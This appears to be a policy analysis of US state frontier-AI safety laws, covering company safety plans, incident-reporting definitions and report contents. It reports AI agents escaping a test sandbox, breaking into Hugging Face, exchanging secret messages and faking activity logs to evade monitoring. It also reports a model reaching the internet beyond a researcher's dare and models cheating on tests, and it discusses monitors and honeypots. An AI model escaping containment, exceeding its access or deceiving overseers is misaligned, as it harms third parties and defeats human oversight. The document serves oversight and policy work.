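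Ball's argument is a good one against writing test scores into a statute, but weaker against requiring companies to choose their own. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Union's code of practice does this. Companies that follow the code define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass it. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show in some other way that it meets the binding rules behind the code. A similar American law would have required Birch to choose a number.

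### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of a company's duty to follow its own safety plan came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and within days the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law. The complaint relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework because OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal plan. OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's reading of the framework, but its reported reply did not deny that the framework was binding.

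The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to hacking on a large scale, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. For that level, a table calls for:

- security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard;
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment;
- safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment.

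Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or evading monitoring. The complaint concerned these safeguards.

The column explaining the risk in the same table says that a model good at hacking could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The column listing the safeguards does not include that condition.

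GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model belonged in that category, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. In one of them, a set of simulated network attacks, it succeeded in 80 percent of scenarios, compared with 53 percent for the previous Codex model. OpenAI added safeguards against misuse. For internal use, it had a system that reviewed the model's activity after the fact, but OpenAI concedes in the system card that this would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

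OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the plan's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, but admitted it had no robust way to measure it.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and that an earlier, weaker model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. It said OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release if they were unclear. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that proxy tests and its own experts' judgment showed no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored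 SB 53, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be calling them ambiguous rather than admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it.

The wording favors the critics. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, before anyone had a stake in the dispute, summarized the rule much as the Midas Project later did, as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity that OpenAI deploys internally on a large scale. But its summary ends with the word "probably", which slightly weakens it as evidence against OpenAI. OpenAI's interpretation also makes sense as policy, because a model that cannot act alone for long is much less likely to sabotage anything.

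The evidence on autonomy is mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. Irregular, a security company, found that the model could solve none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI itself wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", which fits poorly with its defense.

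SB 53 does not specify whose reading of an ambiguous plan counts. The exception for good faith applies only to false statements, so an honest misreading would not excuse a company that failed to follow its plan. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might treat a safety plan the same way. But judges can be reluctant to impose penalties under an unclear rule.

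The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No official outcome had become public by early December 2026.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding a clause about autonomy to its plan before the release. It would then have had to publish and justify the change. Critics might still have objected, but they would have been arguing about whether the new rule was wise.

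### The Critical threshold

A second dispute over the same plan followed in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal hacking test. Calvin said the model appeared to have reached the Critical level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The head of the Midas Project agreed. More was at stake this time because OpenAI says in the framework that it will halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

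A model can count as Critical if it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended, or "hardened", targets when given only a general goal. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in an internal OpenAI service, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems partly by using stolen credentials. That looks close to the definition, but under the plan, OpenAI judges whether the targets were hardened enough.

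On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold. It also described new monitors that read Astra's reasoning, including during training and testing, and trigger a security response that can interrupt risky activity. This is a big improvement on February's after-the-fact review. The plan may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI cited the break-in as well as the threshold, so it is hard to say how much difference the plan made.

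### What comparisons of published plans have found

Twelve frontier AI companies published or updated safety plans in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites. The report found that the plans' effectiveness was uncertain and that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies followed them.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions OpenAI's plan allows, refuses, demands, encourages or discourages, and used a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT to see which risks it covers. The title states their main finding. One reason to believe it is that OpenAI's leadership can reject the safeguards an internal advisory group recommends under the plan. The study covers only the text of one company's plan, not how the company behaves. But it does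 show a limit of SB 53, because a duty to comply with a plan adds little where the plan leaves the company free to choose.

Gallagher used the Midas Project's records to compare plans with conduct at four companies. One of them, xAI, faced a real version of Alder's problem. In August 2025 it published a plan that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The release had no consequences under SB 53, which was not yet in force. Outsiders could spot the conflict only because xAI had committed to a number.

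Google's plan is less exact. In it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

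These cases come from a group that looks for violations, so they cannot show how often companies keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader AI Safety Index that assesses nine leading companies twice a year. According to KQED, the latest edition found that four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines.

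### Weakening a plan

OpenAI loosened its safety plan in April 2025, before any state law applied. It had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released a similar model.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its central promise, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version had created "enormous" pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. This complicates the case for strict plans, because if crossing a threshold means stopping work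 while competitors continue, the people who run the tests have a reason to find that the model has not crossed it.

All three state laws allow a company to weaken its plan without the state's permission. The company only has to review the plan at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The laws set no standard for the justification, so it would probably be enough to say, truthfully, that competitors have released similar models. A false explanation could count as a misleading statement.

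The duty to justify a change applies only to the plan that the law recognizes. If Anthropic's promise to pause appeared only in its voluntary policy, as Gallagher's account implies, SB 53 probably did not require the company to explain why it dropped the promise, though Anthropic did announce the change.

The laws also do not say which version of a plan binds a company during the 30 days it has to publish a change. A company that removed a test from its plan on 1 March could release a model without that test on 2 March and not publish the change until 31 March. It would have to publish its release summary with the model, so an attentive reader might notice that the test was missing. That reader could argue that the old plan still applied on 2 March because it was the only one the public could see.

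## Which incidents must be reported

A company bases its safety plan on what it expects might go wrong, and the state uses incident reports to learn what actually happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. California concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in because it did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

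### The four categories

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly repeat them almost word for word.

| What happens | Must it cause harm? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization | Yes, death or bodily injury |
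| A catastrophic risk materializes | Yes, "harm" |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior |

The harm requirement has odd results. If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of a company's best unreleased model, the company would not have to file an incident report with California unless it learned that someone had died or been injured as a result. But the thieves would be running the model on their own computers, where the company could not see what they did with it.

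The statute is less clear about how much harm the catastrophic risk category requires. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an article from the legal research group LawAI, interprets the category as requiring harm on the scale that defines such a risk, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. That is the natural reading, but the statute only uses the word "harm". If an AI cyberattack could easily have done $1 billion in damage but did $10 million, a prosecutor could argue that the risk had materialized and the company should have reported the attack.

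Legislators added much of the harm requirement late. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, reports that they had narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm" as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

This fits badly with the law's findings, in which the legislature says it wants authorities to hear promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks". Authorities would hear about 50 deaths even without a reporting law. A report would still have some value because it would reveal that an AI model had played a part, which might not be obvious from the event, but it would come too late to warn anyone.

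### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

The agents had been taking an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and tried to keep the agents off the internet. They reached the internet anyway and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find information that would help them do well on the test. Nobody appears to have told them to. KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

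Of the three laws, only California's was in force. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the categories that require harm almost certainly did not apply. Arnold and Llerena divide the remaining category, deception, into three elements and find all of them uncertain.

The first condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They got past its controls, but it is less clear whether they deceived anyone. They may simply have used every available means to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

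In late August, two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation with better evidence. According to METR, as reported by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers normally check the logs first to find out what their agents have done, so faking them looks a lot like deception meant to subvert monitoring.

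The behavior must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and published accounts differ on whether this exclusion covers OpenAI's test. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply because, as far as they know, OpenAI did not design the test to find out whether the agents would attack a real company. OpenAI designed it to measure how well the agents could carry out a specific hacking task in a controlled environment.

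LawAI's reading fits the text better. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, so a test for some other behavior is not exempt, however dangerous that behavior is. KQED's reading would also exempt much of what happens before a release, since companies test unreleased models constantly. KQED also describes the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, which omits the deception category.

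The exclusion makes more sense in another case that KQED describes. A researcher dared an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was isolated from the internet, to escape and send a message. The model did so, and a state office has little use for a report that a model did what a researcher asked. But the model then went further and found a way to reach the wider internet, and it is less clear whether the exclusion covers that too.

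Finally, the behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. They point out that most improvements in AI models increase the possible consequences of what agents do, and that a break-in with no injuries and little financial loss falls far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

That describes the harm fairly, but the element concerns risk. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models evading their developer's control. The break-in involved both, though not at the scale the definition requires. The statute also provides no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. The increase was probably large compared with what most officials believed about AI agents in June 2026, but it may have been small compared with what OpenAI already knew from its own testing.

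The state decided that the event did not qualify. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. METR and Redwood then published their findings, but in September the office's position had not changed. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true of ordinary hacks, but it does not explain which element of a reportable incident was missing in this case.

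The office's view is not final, because the attorney general enforces the law and no court has interpreted the definition. The evidence now public supports a reasonable argument that OpenAI did have to report the break-in. That argument depends mostly on the element of increased risk.

Arnold and Llerena object more fundamentally that the test is circular, because officials often cannot tell whether agents were deceptive, or whether an event shows increased risk, until they have the information that a report is supposed to provide. The New York and Illinois laws reduce this problem slightly by requiring a report once a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" one, so a company with suspicious logs and an unfinished investigation could more easily stay silent there. But even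 in New York, the company would have to report only if it believed that every element of the test was met.

### The same facts under Utah's bill

If Utah had passed H.B. 286, it would have been in force for ten weeks when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The bill has the same deception category, but two of its other categories are broader. (It also has a separate category for child safety incidents, which is irrelevant here.)

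The Utah Legislature's text would have required large developers to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or any theft, alteration or accidental release of them, even if nobody was hurt. This would have covered the foreign intelligence agency example above. It probably would not have covered the break-in, because the agents seem to have been looking for information about a test. Most of the models Hugging Face hosts are also far too small to count as frontier models, and anyone can download their weights anyway.

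The loss-of-control category is more likely to apply. Under H.B. 286, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, or if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The state would not have had to show that the agents deceived anyone, and this category has no exclusion for evaluations.

Two disputes would have remained. The first is over "loss of control", which the bill does not define. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because it could have shut the agents down at any time, but this argument is weak if the company did not know there was anything to shut down. OpenAI may also have since conceded the point. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state's November lawsuit, OpenAI admitted that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". The second dispute, over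 increased catastrophic risk, would have been the same as in California.

H.B. 286 would therefore have made a report more likely without guaranteeing one. Its category for model weights, however, is too broad because it sets no minimum level of seriousness. If an engineer had opened a file of weights without permission, out of curiosity, that would have been a reportable incident, just like a theft by a foreign government.

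### Other ways to define a reportable incident

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. He is probably right. SB 1047 included incidents in which a model autonomously did something no user had requested, and the agents plainly did that. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in did.

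In Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report events such as a model evading oversight or showing dangerous capabilities. The break-in fits "evading oversight" much better than it fits California's deception category.

Under Moran's other trigger, dangerous capabilities, a test result alone could require a report. A developer might have to tell the government that a model had become very good at hacking before the model had hacked anyone. This would give officials early warning, but a developer chooses which tests to run, so it could avoid some reports by not testing for the capability.

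A third approach is to require companies to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are generally far more common than disasters, so officials can learn from them without waiting for casualties. For example, KQED reports that OpenAI disclosed a near miss the day before it acknowledged its part in the break-in. The company had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped from its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could have made this reportable in California.

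It can be difficult to decide what nearly happened. If a model tries to leave its test environment and fails, it may be unclear how close it came to succeeding, and the company has an obvious interest in concluding that it wasn't close. A rule would be easier to apply if it listed specific events, such as a model leaving its assigned environment, altering its logs or using a password that nobody gave it. A company could then check whether the event happened without guessing what might have followed.

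Arnold and Llerena propose the broadest trigger for reporting. They would require companies to report the information most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that suggest advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. Companies would have to report any loss of control or deception, but events involving neither could also qualify. They would reserve the narrow categories in today's laws for more burdensome disclosures.

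The break-in would clearly qualify, since it surprised nearly everyone. The proposal also has the right aim, because there is little point in collecting reports from which officials learn nothing. But if it became law, companies would have to predict what officials would find surprising, and a judge might hesitate to fine a company for predicting badly. A company that had long warned that its agents might escape could even argue that an escape was no surprise.

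Arnold and Llerena would address some of this by letting an agency refine the categories by regulation. The agency could publish examples and drop types of event that it already understands well. California's emergency office has no such power, so widening the list of incidents would take a new law. The yearly review in SB 53 covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, though a spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated". New York's office might be able to widen its list by regulation, because its statute lets it add reporting duties.

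### The costs of a low threshold and a high one

The most obvious drawback of a low threshold is the number of reports it would produce. California attributes at least 80 losses of control to OpenAI. If five other large developers had similar numbers, the state would receive about 500 reports. A small team of specialists could read that many, especially since current law requires only a short description of each event.

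A careless definition could produce far more reports. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report that found AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every such attempt counted, companies might file thousands of nearly identical reports. Officials would get used to skimming them and could miss a serious one. A rule would also have to make clear that an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which Mission Local says about 700 agents joined, is one incident.

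A low threshold could also discourage candid testing. Developers can discover much of this behavior only by looking for it. If every bad result meant a report to the government, a company would have a reason to run fewer tests, choose easier ones or write less down. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that requiring companies to report what their risk assessments find rewards those that skip the assessments or do them badly. They propose setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymize some reports. Minimum requirements would be a big change, because none of the three state laws sets a minimum amount of testing.

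This worry is weaker for events that affect others outside the company. A developer cannot count on hiding a break-in at another business by testing less carefully, because the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did.

The drawbacks of a high threshold are harder to see, because officials never learn about the incidents that fall below it. In July KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and warned that the silence of Meta, Google DeepMind and others did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta disclosed a break-in of its own soon afterwards. Arnold and Llerena also note that voluntary disclosure puts companies at a disadvantage, since they attract more scrutiny than companies that say nothing.

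A lower threshold might have given California an earlier warning. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, and that the public learned of it only in September, from Reuters. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If the company knew about the website then and had been required to report it, California would have learned of it about two months before the attack on Hugging Face became public. The emergency office might have done nothing with the report, but it could have asked whether OpenAI had changed how it ran its tests.

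A lower threshold therefore seems worthwhile if lawmakers treat urgent and routine events differently. Companies could promptly report any event that affects outsiders or compromises a frontier model's weights, and list less serious near misses in the regular summaries of risk from internal use that large developers already send the state. Arnold and Llerena also favor periodic reporting, and think that even events like the Hugging Face break-in may not need an immediate report. That seems too slow for an attack on another company, which may still be in danger.

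### OpenAI's request to change SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

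Both outlets presented this as a reversal. OpenAI did oppose SB 1047 in 2024, but the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis does not list the company among the opponents of SB 53.

OpenAI's request was narrower than the headlines suggested. In the passage that Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor models but does not mention a duty to report what the monitoring finds. The word "could" is helpful because it would include near misses. But the conduct must threaten both a third party's security and its confidential information, so the duty would not cover agents that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files, or agents that copied OpenAI's own weights.

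Extending the law to models in training and evaluation would also solve only part of the problem. SB 53's reporting duty already applies to unreleased frontier models, and the state's form must record whether an incident involved internal use. The break-in went unreported because of the harm requirement and the narrow deception category. However, a model becomes a frontier model only when its training passes 10^26 operations, so the law may not cover incidents involving a model that is still below that threshold partway through training.

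The table applies the competing definitions to four events in which nobody is physically hurt. For OpenAI's proposal, "yes" means only that the event fits its definition of a serious incident.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | Utah's H.B. 286 | OpenAI's proposal | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agents escape a test and take another company's confidential data | Disputed | Probably | Yes | Yes |
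| Agents escape a test and shut down a hospital's computers without taking data | Disputed | Probably | No | Yes |
| A model cheats on a test in a familiar way | No | No | No | Probably not |

OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August, which left little chance of a quick amendment. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, but they did not change SB 53's list of reportable incidents.

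CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) reports that on 18 September Newsom told two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to expand reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks. He also asked for proposals on outside evaluators, independent verification of safety plans and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. He had already raised the possibility of a special legislative session. The agencies can only recommend changes, so any new definition of a reportable incident would need the legislature's approval.

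If legislators amended the loss-of-control category by deleting the words "causing death or bodily injury", companies would have to report every loss of control, however trivial, and would argue about what counts as one. If legislators copied Utah's wording instead, the state would get fewer reports, but a company in OpenAI's position could still argue that its agents' break-in had not shown a material increase in catastrophic risk.

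## What a report contains and who sees it

After a reportable incident, the company sends the state a short report. In California and New York, the report has to contain only four facts, and the public may never see any of them.

Suppose that Alder, the invented company with the strict safety plan, operates in California, New York and Illinois in 2027, when all three will require incident reports. On Monday 1 March, an engineer notices that the activity logs of an internal coding agent, which runs on a frontier model, don't match the network records. By noon on Thursday 4 March, her team has good reason to believe that the agent altered its logs to escape Alder's monitoring, and that this shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. They confirm it on Monday 15 March.

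### When the report is due

In New York and Illinois, Alder must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. Its reports are due by noon on Sunday 7 March, eight days before the team is sure.

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, counted from the day the developer "discovers" it. Alder's deadline is 30 March if discovery means confirmation, or 19 March if a reasonable belief is enough. No court has decided which reading is right.

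Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul proposed California's 15-day reporting deadline for New York and wanted to require reports only for incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders persuaded her to accept a shorter deadline and to require a report whenever a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

A report written after three days will often be incomplete. Under California's reporting section, in the copy on the legal research site Counsel Stack, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" but does not have to. If Alder told California that one agent had altered its logs, then learned in April that forty had, it could leave the report unchanged. The ban on misleading statements would probably not require a correction, because the original report was reasonable when Alder wrote it.

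California sets a shorter deadline when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, giving the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Illinois also has a 24-hour deadline, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

California's emergency rule has a gap because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If thieves copied Alder's weights and announced plans to use them to attack a hospital the next day, the rule would not apply, since a theft of weights does not qualify until somebody has died or been hurt. Alder would presumably call the police anyway. Utah's H.B. 286 would have required it to, because the bill counted any theft of weights as an incident.

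| Law or bill | Deadline | Deadline runs from | Who must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery | Every frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief | Every frontier developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief | Every frontier developer | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
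| Utah H.B. 286 (failed) | 15 days | Discovery | Large frontier developers | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |

### Four facts

California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. New York requires the same information, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management. Utah's bill listed no required contents and let the state's AI office write rules for the reporting process.

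Alder could meet California's requirements with a two-sentence report: "On 1 March 2027, a frontier model in internal use altered its activity logs. This qualifies because the model deceived us to subvert our monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk."

An official who read this would not know how Alder noticed, how long the agent had been doing it, or whether Alder had switched it off. Arnold and Llerena list the questions outsiders needed answered after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, how quickly it alerted the people affected, and what it would change before testing resumed. A report with only the four facts would answer almost none of these questions.

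Researchers have proposed more detailed forms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) identifies the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap and proposes a template to fill it. It also describes an earlier proposal by Dixon and Frase for reports that cover the severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the surrounding context. California's form does not have to include separate questions about any of these.

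The state would also have trouble finding out more later. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the company must keep. California requires a company that redacts its published safety plan to keep the full text for five years, but it has no such rule for incident logs. Alder could delete its logs on its normal schedule in June, unless it expected a lawsuit or an official investigation, in which case general rules against destroying evidence would apply.

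New York could fix some of this without a new law. It has the power to add reporting duties, which it could use to put more questions on the form or make companies publish some of their answers.

### Where the report can go

In California, developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which must review them. The office also accepts reports from members of the public, but it can choose whether to review those.

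The emergency office or the attorney general can pass a developer's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list of recipients doesn't include other AI developers, who might have the same problem, or any business that the developer's AI agents have broken into.

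The statute does not say what the emergency office should do after its review. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. SB 53 does not let the office fine anyone or order a company to change its practices, so in a serious case its most useful step would probably be to call the attorney general.

In Illinois, the attorney general and the emergency management agency receive the report at the same time, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The agency therefore doesn't have to forward it to the attorney general, the official who can sue.

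New York's arrangement seems more likely to get reports read. Its new office is part of a department that already supervises banks and insurers, and fees from large developers will fund it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### What the public learns

Alder's report is exempt from the public-records laws of both California and New York. Utah's bill offered weaker protection. Under its text, the AI office "may" classify a report as protected if the company claims business confidentiality in writing and gives its reasons, as the state's records law requires. Without that claim, the report might have become public.

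Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, such as safety plans and release summaries. The redaction clauses do not mention reports to the state, so Alder could not rely on them to redact its report to California.

From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

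Anonymity will be difficult in an industry this small. If the office reviews three incidents in a year and one was a famous break-in, readers will know which company was involved. To prevent this, the office may have to remove so much detail that the report contains little more than the number of incidents.

Data-breach laws, which every state has, take almost the opposite approach. In California, a business that loses unencrypted personal data must tell the Californians affected, and since January 2026 it has generally had 30 days to do so. The notice must explain what happened, what information was involved, what the business is doing about it, and what the recipient can do. If the notice goes to more than 500 residents, the business must also send a copy to the attorney general, who posts it online.

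None of the three AI laws requires a developer to notify the people affected. If Alder's agent had also copied patient records from a clinic, the clinic would have to tell its patients once it knew about the breach. But SB 53 would not require Alder to tell the clinic, so the state could know about the break-in before the clinic did.

The difference is partly justified. People whose card numbers have leaked can cancel their cards, while nobody outside Alder can do anything about an agent that alters Alder's own logs. This is a good reason not to require a personal notice after every AI incident, but it does not explain why a developer can stay silent when its agents have entered somebody else's computers.

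### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers also send the states periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They send these even when no incident has occurred, so officials could learn about a dangerous model before it does any harm.

Reports matter most for models that the public cannot use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies usually run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. Some employees use versions without the normal safety filters. Internal models may also have access to the company's code, training systems and model weights, and they get limited outside scrutiny.

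The default schedule of one summary every three months is slow enough to miss the entire period between a model's first internal use and its public announcement. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, six weeks later. On the same timeline, a company that sent summaries on 20 February and 20 May could announce a model before mentioning it to the state.

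California also lets the company choose a different schedule, as long as it is "reasonable" and the company tells the emergency office in writing. Utah's bill would have required the state to agree to the change.

The laws specify almost nothing about what a summary should contain. Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to fill that gap, and they say it goes beyond the legal minimum. They ask companies to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to use internally. The safety case should address the danger of a model misbehaving on its own initiative and the danger of an employee misusing or stealing a model.

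For each danger, the company should discuss means, motive and opportunity. If the danger is a misbehaving model, evidence about means could include the share of the company's real software tasks that the model can complete. Evidence about motive could come from "honeypot" tests, in which the model appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against the company. For opportunity, the company would describe what the model has permission to do and how well it monitors the model.

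The guide also calls for the strongest arguments against the company's own conclusions, and for any troubling behavior seen during internal use, even if it did no damage. It sets a "deliberately low" threshold for reporting this behavior. The summaries would then include near misses, many of which fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

Its schedule is also better than the legal one. A company should send an update within 14 days if new evidence undermines a safety case, or if it starts using a riskier model that the case does not cover. A significant and unforeseen security incident should also prompt a new safety case. If OpenAI had followed this advice after its agents broke into Hugging Face, California would have received a detailed account, whether or not the break-in was legally reportable, by about 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role.

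The guide is less convincing where Delaney and colleagues say a company should show that its internal use of AI adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. That test gets easier to pass as public models become more dangerous, so a company could keep passing it while the total risk rises.

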